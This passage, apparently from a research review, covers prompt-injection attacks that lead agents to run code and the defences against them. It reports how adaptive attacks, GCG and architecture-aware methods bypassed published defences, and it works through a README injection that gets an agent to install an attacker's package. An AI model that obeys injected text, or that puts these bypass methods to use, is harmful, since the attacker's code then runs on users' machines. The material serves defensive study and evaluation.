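Developers who respond usually do so quickly. Shen and colleagues found that the median time to a fix was 11 days. But 62 of the 221 vulnerabilities in their study had no fix, and 43 of the 159 that developers had tried to fix were still exploitable. Another 12 were safe only if whoever installed the software configured it correctly. Shi and colleagues found that maintainers of MCP servers were generally slow to respond.

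More than half of the 43 failed repairs involved model output passed to a tool. Developers in the study most often repaired vulnerabilities by filtering dangerous input. They did this for 93 vulnerabilities and used an isolated environment for only two. Filters are easy to add because they don't require changes to the rest of the program. Incomplete filters accounted for 24 of the failed repairs. In 17 others, the developers had only published a warning or moved the code into a package marked experimental.

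LangChain did both with PALChain, a component that has a model write Python to solve reasoning and arithmetic problems. The developers first blocked certain imports and functions. Researchers got around the filter, the developers extended it, and researchers got around it again. One developer eventually acknowledged that blocking dangerous constructs could never guarantee safety, and the team moved PALChain into an experimental package. An allowlist like the hotel finder's would not have suited PALChain because its users wanted the model to be able to write almost any code.

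Some developers think the responsibility isn't theirs. A Langflow developer argued that even a sandbox wouldn't be enough and that administrators shouldn't let clients execute code. A LlamaIndex developer wrote that "There will ALWAYS be exploits when you have something like text to SQL". Both have a point, since developers alone can't make a tool harmless if it runs whatever a model writes. But the people who install these tools may know less about the risks than their developers do, and Shen and colleagues doubt that many users will configure the tools safely.

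AI repair agents also have trouble with these flaws. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of agent and model on the 41 flaws that need a model and on 75 other flaws in AI software. Two of the five agents handled only Python, so they attempted fewer. A repair counted only if it blocked the attack and left the program's normal functions working. On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the flaws that need a model, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for the other flaws.

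The models behind that average differ widely. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the OpenHands agent repaired 22 of the 41 flaws (53.7%) and 56% of the others, so there was almost no gap. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it repaired 41.5% of the 41 and 60% of the others. The average also includes GPT-4o, a much older model, with which OpenHands repaired three of the 41. GPT-5.2-Codex dates from 2025, so current models may well do better.

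Ma and colleagues also checked whether other factors could explain the gap. Before any adjustment, the odds of a successful repair were 0.58 times as high for flaws that need a model as for other flaws (1 means no difference). Adjusting for the agent, programming language, severity or year one at a time barely changed this ratio. Adjusting for all the factors together raised it to 0.78, which suggests that they explain part of the gap.

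The paper also reports a gap of 15.5 points from conventional software vulnerabilities, but this comparison is less reliable because it uses published results from other benchmarks. Several of those results come from SWE-bench, which tests agents on ordinary programming problems, not specifically on security flaws.

OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 75% of the flaws in which the application executes generated code, where the dangerous call is often easy to find, but only two of seven flaws involving generated queries and two of seven involving tool actions. In one LlamaIndex flaw, a model could write a database command that created files on the server. An agent tried to repair it by rejecting queries that contained a certain word, which also blocked harmless queries where the word was part of a name. The human developers instead used a database feature that blocks the dangerous action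 however the query is worded.

### Have criminals used these attacks?

The vulnerability studies don't show how often real attackers exploit these flaws, because the attackers in them were researchers. Evidence from real attacks is also easy to misread, because security products that scan web pages or emails for injected instructions count attempts, whether or not any code runs. Their totals may include researchers' tests and hidden text that job applicants write for recruitment software, and much of the text they count may never reach an agent that can run code.

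In the known incidents, attempts need to be distinguished from confirmed code execution. In the campaign Pillar Security described, Claude Code refused a real injection attempt, and the injection ran no code. The same campaign compromised Trivy's pipeline, but that alone does not show that a model followed injected text. The malware under an abandoned package name involved no prompt injection, and Tenet Security's fake error reports came from researchers. Of these cases, the compromised Cline release is the closest to criminal use of the whole chain, because a known route led from an issue title to a shell.

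Confirmed cases probably understate the problem, because a victim who finds malware or a stolen password may have no reason to connect it with a web page an agent read days earlier. The page's text may have changed or disappeared by then, and ordinary system logs record which process started a command but not what the model had read. To confirm such an attack, an investigator needs both the agent's record of its context and tool calls and the machine's record of what ran.

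## Can a model be trained to tell instructions from data?

Most of the attacks that need a model would fail if the model treated untrusted text only as data. Databases already allow this separation, so a well-built web application can store an entry full of SQL commands without running any of them. Researchers have tried to get language models to do the same by training them, changing their architecture and filtering their input. The newest models are much harder to hijack, but none of these methods guarantees the separation as a database does.

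### How parameterised queries cured SQL injection

Before a database runs a query, it parses the text to work out which parts are commands and which are values. SQL injection works because the visitor's entry is already in the query at that point. With a parameterised query, the application first sends a template with a gap in it:

```
SELECT * FROM hotels WHERE city = ?
```

The database parses this template, which fixes the query's structure, and only then binds the visitor's entry to the gap. It never parses the entry, so it treats SQL commands typed into the form as the name of a city. This holds for every entry, so nobody has to recognise the malicious ones.

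*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces the underlying mistake to payphones. Early telephone networks sent control tones over the same line as the caller's voice. A hobbyist known as Captain Crunch found that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the tone that signaled a caller had hung up, and used it to make free calls. The telephone companies eventually separated the control signals from the voices.

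Separating instructions from data is hard for a language model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. "Please send Daniel the report" could be a request to the agent or a line in an email that the agent has been asked to summarise, and no parser could tell which from the sentence alone.

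### Is prompt injection a form of code injection?

David C's post for the National Cyber Security Centre argues that training can't fully solve the problem, because a model that only predicts the next token has no built-in distinction between instructions and data to enforce. Databases have one, as do processors that tag areas of memory with their purpose. David C therefore describes training, detectors and special markings for data as attempts to "overlay" the distinction on language models. He expects these measures to reduce the risk but not remove it, and advises against using a language model in systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

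He also fears that developers are now building language models into applications the way they once built SQL into websites, without protection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted SQL. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

Chen, Piet and colleagues take the opposite view, calling prompt injection "yet another instance of this vulnerability pattern". They propose what they see as the natural fix, a model with separate inputs for instructions and data.

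The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Chen, Piet and colleagues accept that a second input isn't enough, because the model still has to learn to ignore instructions that arrive through it. Ordinary software can guarantee that a stranger's text enters only as data, but training can't guarantee how the model will treat that text, because it generalises from examples. So prompt injection does have the same cause as code injection, but David C is right that the available remedy is weaker.

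David C's point about the next token doesn't show that the problem is permanent, though, and he says only that it is "very possible" that total mitigation will never come. Processors also ran whatever bytes they were pointed at until designers added a way to mark memory as non-executable. Current models lack a comparable boundary, but it may still be possible to build one. Experiments are needed to show how good a boundary training or a new architecture can provide.

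### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, gave the property a definition. They treat a model `g` as a function of two inputs, an instruction and some data. They take a task `s`, some data `d` and a probe `x`, which is a short extra instruction, and compare the model's output when the probe is in the data with its output when the probe is in the instruction:

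```
sep(g) = average over (s, d, x) of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )
```

`D` measures how much the two output distributions differ. A model that simply joins its inputs together scores zero, because the probe has the same effect in both places.

Nobody can compute this exactly because a model has too many possible outputs. The researchers instead look for a "witness", a word that should appear only if the model obeys the probe. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the answer contains "murder", the model obeyed the probe. The practical score uses only the cases where the witness appears when the probe is in the instruction. It measures how often, in those cases, the witness is absent when the probe is in the data instead. A separate utility score measures how often the model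 answers the probe when it is in the instruction.

On 9,160 such cases, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% with simple prompts. More capable models tended to do worse. GPT-4 scored 20.8% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%, perhaps because a stronger model can carry out the task and the probe at once. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues then tried three remedies on the seven models whose weights were available:

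| Method | Average separation | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Prompt with explicit warnings | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 96.0% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, but the models also ignored many instructions they should have followed. GPT-4 was an exception, since a better prompt alone raised its separation to 95.3% and its utility to 96.6%. It still obeyed hundreds of probes in the data, and it may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to generate parts of the test.

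The simple-prompt scores are probably a little unfair because the researchers put the data in the part of the prompt meant for user messages, which models learn to obey. The high scores are also too flattering because the probes were harmless questions, not designed to get past a defence.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Wallace and colleagues proposed the first widely used training method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compare a model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and suggest ranking instructions by privilege instead. The application's system prompt ranks above the user's messages, which rank above tool output. They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between these levels so that it would defer to the higher one. OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via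 Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily.

The ranking only decides what happens when instructions conflict. If a stranger's text presents a harmful command as another step in the user's task, the model may not detect a conflict. The ranking also depends on each message being labelled with its correct source. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that frameworks for coding agents can relabel a tool's output as a user's message, for example when one agent delegates work to another.

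StruQ has only two levels but controls the labels more strictly. Its front end separates the instruction from the data with reserved tokens and deletes those tokens from the data, so a stranger can't forge the boundary. The model then trains on ordinary examples mixed with examples that have an extra instruction in the data. In the second kind, the correct answer `y_w` responds only to the real instruction, and training makes that answer more likely for the input `x`:

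```
minimise  −log p(y_w | x)
```

StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack tested to below 2%. Automatically optimised attacks were harder to stop. One of these, GCG, uses the model's internal calculations to search for a string of tokens that makes the model obey the injected instruction. GCG succeeded 97% of the time on an undefended Llama model and 58% on the StruQ version.

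Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, suspected that StruQ's training was incomplete because the model saw only good answers. SecAlign gives it a bad answer as well, `y_l`, which obeys the injected instruction. The training method, direct preference optimisation, rewards the model for widening the gap between the two:

```
minimise  −log σ( β·log[ p(y_w | x) / p0(y_w | x) ] − β·log[ p(y_l | x) / p0(y_l | x) ] )
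```

Here `p0` is the model before this training, `β` sets how much a given change in probability counts, and `σ` maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A program can generate both answers from existing training data, so nobody has to label them by hand.

SecAlign models were trained against only two simple kinds of attack, but their resistance seemed to generalise to others. In tests, hand-written attacks never succeeded, and optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. Pandya and colleagues later designed attacks around the models' architecture in *May I have your Attention?* (2025). According to Narisetty and colleagues, these broke both StruQ and SecAlign with success rates of up to 85–95%. Such attacks need access to the model's weights, so an attacker can't run them directly on a model available only as a service.

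### Separate embeddings for data

In the methods above, a word enters the model's first layer in the same form whether it comes from the developer or a stranger, so the model has to infer the source from the surrounding markers. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the distinction into the architecture.

A language model begins by converting each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instruction tokens unchanged and rotates those of data tokens by 90 degrees, splitting the list into pairs and turning each pair `(a, b)` into `(−b, a)`. The same word is therefore represented differently depending on whether it is an instruction or data. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no trainable parameters. Developers can add it to an existing model and then fine-tune the model to use it. The software around the model decides which tokens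 are data, so text in a document cannot change its own label.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues fine-tuned several open models in this way, without showing them any attacks. Separation scores rose by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points over ordinary models with the same training, and usefulness barely changed. The attack success rates, averaged across the models, fell on all four indirect-injection tests:

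| Test | Ordinary model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

ASIDE partly answers David C, because rotating the embeddings gives the model a built-in difference between instructions and data. However, nothing enforces that difference, and the model sometimes follows instructions in the data even though the label reaches it intact. In a processor, the hardware blocks the execution of memory marked as data, whereas the model's response to the label is still learned. The tests also covered only single exchanges with small models, not agents that read tool results for an hour.

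### Detectors and warnings

A detector is a separate program that checks text for injections, usually a small language model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Developers like detectors because they can add one without changing the main model. But a detector is also a trained model, so an attacker can search for text that fools it. It also often lacks the context to tell whether a note telling staff to delete a temporary file is an attack or an office procedure, and blocking all such notes would block a lot of ordinary work. David C warns in particular against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways.

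Another option is to warn the model about the risks of its tools. In July 2026 Shi and colleagues described SpellSmith, which rewrites the tool descriptions that MCP servers give to models. They collected 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found that only 7% of the descriptions contained any security guidance. SpellSmith uses a tool's name, description and arguments to estimate what could go wrong, then adds a warning about which requests to refuse. Before each call, it also prompts the model to reconsider whether the call fits the user's request and whether the arguments look dangerous.

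The researchers tested this on GPT-4o with 792 malicious prompts based on real flaws in MCP servers:

| Tool description | Attack success without the second check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Specific but wrong warning | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With both measures in place, only one of the 792 prompts ever worked. Most of the improvement came from the second check. A warning about the wrong flaw helped nearly as much as a warning about the right one, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model more cautious in general. A more cautious model may also refuse legitimate calls, but the experiments measured only attacks.

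SpellSmith could be useful for a server whose code nobody can change. But the 0.04% was measured on a fixed set of prompts from the user's side of the conversation, so it doesn't predict how well the method would work against text planted in a web page by someone who knew about the check. SpellSmith also doesn't fix the flaw in the server, whereas a parameterised command would.

### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

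In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew the defence they faced. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Their automated attacks all work in a loop. A program generates some injected texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best texts to write the next batch. In one version a language model rewrites the most promising texts, and in another the attacking model learns from its successes. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

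Ten of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted and untrusted text differently | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | A larger successor to SecAlign | 96% |
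| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had held the success rate of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, to as little as 1%, and Meta SecAlign had held it to 2%. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

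These attackers had large budgets and plenty of feedback. When attacking detectors, the program received the detector's confidence score after each try. An attacker who leaves text on a web page may never learn whether an agent read it, but can get much of this feedback beforehand by practising in private on the same framework and model. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

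### Why fixed tests were misleading

A fixed test measures the share of untrusted texts `u` in a list that succeed as attacks. An attacker needs only one `u` that works and can look outside the list, so a defence could block every text on the list and still fail against a simple variation.

The lists of attacks also predated the defences, so developers could train on the known attacks, or on similar ones, and then test on more of the same. This is a minor fault in most machine learning, where future cases resemble past ones, but in security the attacker deliberately picks cases that are different. Image recognition researchers had learned this years earlier, when models trained against a fixed set of doctored images failed against new ones. They made real progress only by generating new attacks throughout training.

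The test tasks were often too easy as well. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and found that most benchmarks state the whole task in the user's prompt. A defence can then score well by making the agent ignore everything it reads, but real agents have to follow configuration files or decide what to do next from a tool's output. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks that require this, and none was secure, useful and fast at the same time.

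Even perfect separation of instructions from data would have limits, because a coding agent that never followed instructions in documents couldn't set up a project from its README.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

An attacker can often try more than once, so a single success rate may say little about the risk. In 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. (Narisetty and colleagues describe these as results from coding tests, but Anthropic's own report on the model lists Gray Swan's benchmark separately from those.)

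If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in `k` attempts would be:

```
1 − (1 − 0.047)^k
```

That gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The real model was more resistant than this, especially over a hundred attempts.

The likeliest reason is that the scenarios weren't equally difficult. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones, and after that most of the remaining attempts go to scenarios where the model is strong. Suppose, for example, that attacks never work in 37% of the scenarios and have a 7.5% chance per attempt in the other 63%. The formula becomes `0.63 × (1 − 0.925^k)`, which comes very close to the reported figures:

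| Attempts | Reported | Equal chance everywhere | 37% of scenarios never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The benchmark may not divide so neatly, since many other mixtures would fit the three numbers. The attempts may also have been similar, so that if one failed, the next probably would too. More attempts could also raise the figure above 63%, because a hundred attempts can't distinguish a scenario where the attack never works from one where it works once in ten thousand tries.

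Defenders can't tell from the average which scenarios are most dangerous. In the example, an attacker who finds a weak scenario has a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The attacker may also improve with practice, which the formula doesn't account for.

### How far have models improved?

AI companies publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. Anthropic's cards for 2026 show large improvements, but the tests changed during the year:

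| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding in a restricted environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% after one attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | New Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% after one attempt, 2.0% after 15 |
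| Claude Opus 5, July | Browsing, with Anthropic's own software | 0% in 129 scenarios |

VentureBeat reported both results for Opus 4.6. The model resisted every attack in one setting but usually failed to in the other, which shows that its resistance depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 78.6% figure only to 57.1%.

The coding results are the most relevant to remote code execution. Digital Applied (2026) reports attack success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, a fivefold difference, in a test that allowed 200 adaptive attempts per scenario. These appear to be rates per attempt, in which case they don't show how many scenarios had at least one successful attack. In February, the older Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of zero on coding. Unless Opus 4.8 was worse, the test had become harder, so the two Opus results aren't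 comparable.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 includes a benchmark that Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States. TechFeed reports that it has 28 scenarios covering coding, other tools and screen use, with 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. The attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had nearly perfect scores, so the 2.0% can't be compared directly with Opus 4.5's 63.0%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the new benchmark.

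The 1,130 attacks seem to be a fixed collection. If so, Nasr and colleagues' warning applies to this result too. The attacks are a demanding test because they worked on many earlier models, but nobody designed them to beat Opus 5.

The zero for browsing comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result applies to Anthropic's own software and may not hold when the same model runs in another framework. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce no successes.

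The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% for rival models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 63.0% for Opus 4.5 on the same benchmark. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these results are weak evidence about their current ones. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

Outside tests have produced less reassuring results than those in the system cards. In *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code*, veganmosfet (2026) made ten attempts in July, and some ended with the agent running untrusted code. Fu and colleagues' error-message attacks also worked on Claude Code more than half the time, though possibly with an older model.

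Better training makes prompt injection harder, and an attacker who targets a single developer may now fail. But an injection on a public page can reach many agents, so even a 0.2% success rate may be enough to compromise some of them.

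## How can an agent be designed so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions?

An injection can do much less harm if the model that reads it has no tools. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which splits an agent into two models for this reason. A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools. It never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools and can only return values.

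The returned values could still carry an injection from the quarantined model to the privileged one, so Willison suggested keeping them out of the privileged model's context. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that has to find an email address in a document and send an email to it. The quarantined model finds the address, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as `$VAR$`. The privileged model then generates a call to send an email to `$VAR$`, and the software fills in the real address when it makes the call.

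With this split, the quarantined model cannot start an action even if it follows every injection it reads. However, the privileged model has to plan the work without seeing the untrusted text.

### CaMeL: a program written in advance

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a complete agent on this pattern and called it CaMeL. Its privileged model writes a whole program before the agent reads anything. Suppose a user asks for today's schedule to go to their boss, John Doe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a program much like this one:

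```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
text     = quarantined_model("format this data", schedule)
email.write(text, "john.doe@company.com")
```

CaMeL handles such a request in five steps:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and the tool descriptions.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the calendar and stores the result.
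3. The quarantined model formats the stored text and returns the new version to the interpreter.
4. The interpreter keeps a record with every value of where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the records of the arguments. It might, for example, refuse to email the schedule to someone who has no right to see it.

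If a calendar entry contains an instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger, the agent doesn't send them, because no line of the program does that. The injection also can't change the recipient, since the address came from the user. But the quarantined model writes the body of the email, so the injection can still cause John to receive a false schedule.

When a program that the privileged model wrote fails, CaMeL gives the model the error message and asks it to try again. The message can contain outside text, so CaMeL censors it first. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, point out that this censoring has no formal guarantee.

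According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels, which are ways to infer a secret from a program's behavior. One used an indirect dependency between values, and the other used an error that the attacker could trigger. Both reveal information but don't let the attacker choose a tool, so they matter more for privacy than for code execution.

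### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. Each environment also has a set of attacker goals, such as making a payment. Each test pairs a user task with one of these goals and places an injection where the agent will read it. Software then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

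None of AgentDojo's four environments is for programming, so a score on it doesn't show how often an attacker could run code. The tasks are also fairly predictable. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a named file, and a planner can generate both steps, reading the file and then sending money, from the request alone.

A fixed plan alone stops many of the attacks. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of task and attack in the banking environment and found that 97 need a tool call that the user's task would never include. For example, an attack that relies on sending money will usually fail against a program that only lists recent transactions, with or without labels. The other 47 are a harder test because the program already contains the calls the attacker needs.

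The attacks are also a fixed set that predates these defences. Narisetty and colleagues warn that nobody has yet run a standard, independent test of CaMeL against attackers who adapt to it.

### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a more flexible system called FIDES. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which a model chooses one tool call at a time, and labels all the data that passes through the loop.

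Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, public or secret. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. The confidentiality label can instead be a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Cho may read one document and Bob, Cho and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cho may read a text based on both.

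The model's context also has a label. In a simple system, reading one email from a stranger makes the whole context untrusted, and the policy then blocks every consequential tool call for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by storing any part of a tool result with a more restrictive label than the context in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model still sees the trusted parts of the result.

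Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the hidden text. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner asks a quarantined model whether there is a request and accepts only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it asks for the details, which go into another variable, and passes that variable to the calendar. Someone who writes one of the emails can still cause a false appointment, but a yes or no answer cannot carry new instructions to the planner.

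On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reviewed and rejected them. The test somewhat favoured FIDES, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Someone protecting a real agent doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. FIDES also treats tool descriptions as trusted, which may be wrong for an agent that connects to other people's MCP servers.

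FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. Compared with an unprotected agent, however, it lost a lot:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
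| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of the tasks across the four environments, and FIDES with policies completed 50%. About 24 of the 34 points lost are still lost when the policies are off, so they come from GPT-4o's trouble in working with variables, such as confusing their names or making unnecessary calls. A better model reduces this part of the loss, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES went from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks. The other 10 points come from the policies, and a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

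### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to build an agent like this, and each one rules out some kinds of work:

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent can no longer do | What an attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
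| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Respond to results, or do anything not on the list | Which listed action runs, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the plan after learning something | The arguments of the planned calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Reason freely across documents | The answer about the attacker's own document |
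| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Plan from the text itself | The values the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The plan is a program, as in CaMeL | Handle situations the program didn't foresee | The values the program processes |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Use details of the prompt that the query left out | The query |

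An attacker can exploit a fixed plan even when the planned tools look harmless. In one case study, an assistant that organises a user's files commits in advance to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

They don't expect any of these patterns to secure a general-purpose agent. They advise building agents for particular applications and combining patterns.

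### What can be proved

Labels protect an agent only if the software around it never loses them, and Garby and colleagues found several ways CaMeL loses them. Suppose a program changes a public variable only when an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program doesn't change the variable, so CaMeL leaves its label as "public". Anyone who can see that the variable hasn't changed can tell that the balance is high. Dorothy Denning described this problem in the 1970s.

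CaMeL's retry loop leaks information too, because it runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program that retries many times could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. CaMeL also treats text as trusted after a program inserts an untrusted value into it. This may be the most serious of the three problems for remote code execution, since programs often build shell commands by inserting values into text.

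To rule out such mistakes, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus. Every value in it has a label, and every operation passes labels on, including those that prompt a model or run code it has written. A program can also open a separate conversation with the model or clear the current one, so a developer can build the dual-LLM pattern inside the language.

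They proved that every program in the language has a property called noninterference, and checked the proof by computer. Take two runs of the same agent that start with the same trusted input but different untrusted input. The model's output is random, so each run has a range of possible trusted results. Let `μ0(r)` and `μ1(r)` be the probabilities of a trusted result `r` in the two runs. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs get stuck, for example when a policy blocks them. According to the theorem, there is a single set of probabilities `ω` that covers both:

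```
μ0(r) ≤ ω(r)  and  μ1(r) ≤ ω(r)  for every r,   where  Σ ω(r) ≤ 1
```

If every run finishes, `μ0` and `μ1` each add up to 1, so both must equal `ω` and therefore each other. In that case the attacker's text has no influence at all on the trusted results. If some runs get stuck, the attacker may have a limited influence:

```
½ Σ |μ0(r) − μ1(r)|  ≤  average probability of getting stuck
```

If an agent gets stuck in 10% of its runs regardless of what it reads, the two sets of trusted results can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

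FIDES has a weaker guarantee, called explicit secrecy. It covers data that the agent copies or combines, but not what an observer can work out from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues chose this guarantee because under full noninterference an agent could hardly write anything public after reading something secret. CaMeL has no comparable theorem.

The LLMbda theorem depends on developers labelling every source correctly and putting a check in front of every dangerous tool. It does not limit how an attacker can change results labelled untrusted. Real tasks sometimes need an untrusted value to count as trusted, so the language has an `endorse` operation that changes the label. When a program endorses a value, the theorem still guarantees that secrets are protected but no longer limits what that value can influence.

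### A build log and a README

Two small requests to a coding agent show what a fixed plan can and can't do. In one, the developer asks for a summary of a build log, the record of what happened when a computer compiled a program:

```
log     = read_file("build.log")
summary = quarantined_model("summarise the errors", log)
show_user(summary)
```

A stranger may have written part of the log, such as an error message from a package. An injection there can make the summary wrong, but it can't start a process, because the program only reads a file, calls a model without tools and displays text. The developer might still follow bad advice in the summary, and CaMeL explicitly doesn't try to prevent that kind of harm.

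In the other request, the developer asks the agent to install the package that a project's README names:

```
readme = read_file("README.md")
name   = quarantined_model("which package does this name?", readme)
install(name)
```

The plan is just as fixed as before. The developer asked for an installation, the privileged model planned one, and the README can't add a fourth line. But whoever wrote the README chooses `name`, and installing a package can run code that the package's publisher wrote. If the README names an attacker's package, the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine. In the notation used earlier for the chain from text to execution:

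```
name = Q(u)              the quarantined model Q reads the untrusted README u
c    = registry[name]    the registry supplies the code published under that name
E(c)                     the installer runs it
```

No part of the plan depends on `u`, but `c` does. CaMeL separates control from data here, but the attack still succeeds because the installer treats a piece of data as a reference to code. Parameterised queries work because a database never needs to run the value, whereas an installer has to fetch or run code based on a name to be useful.

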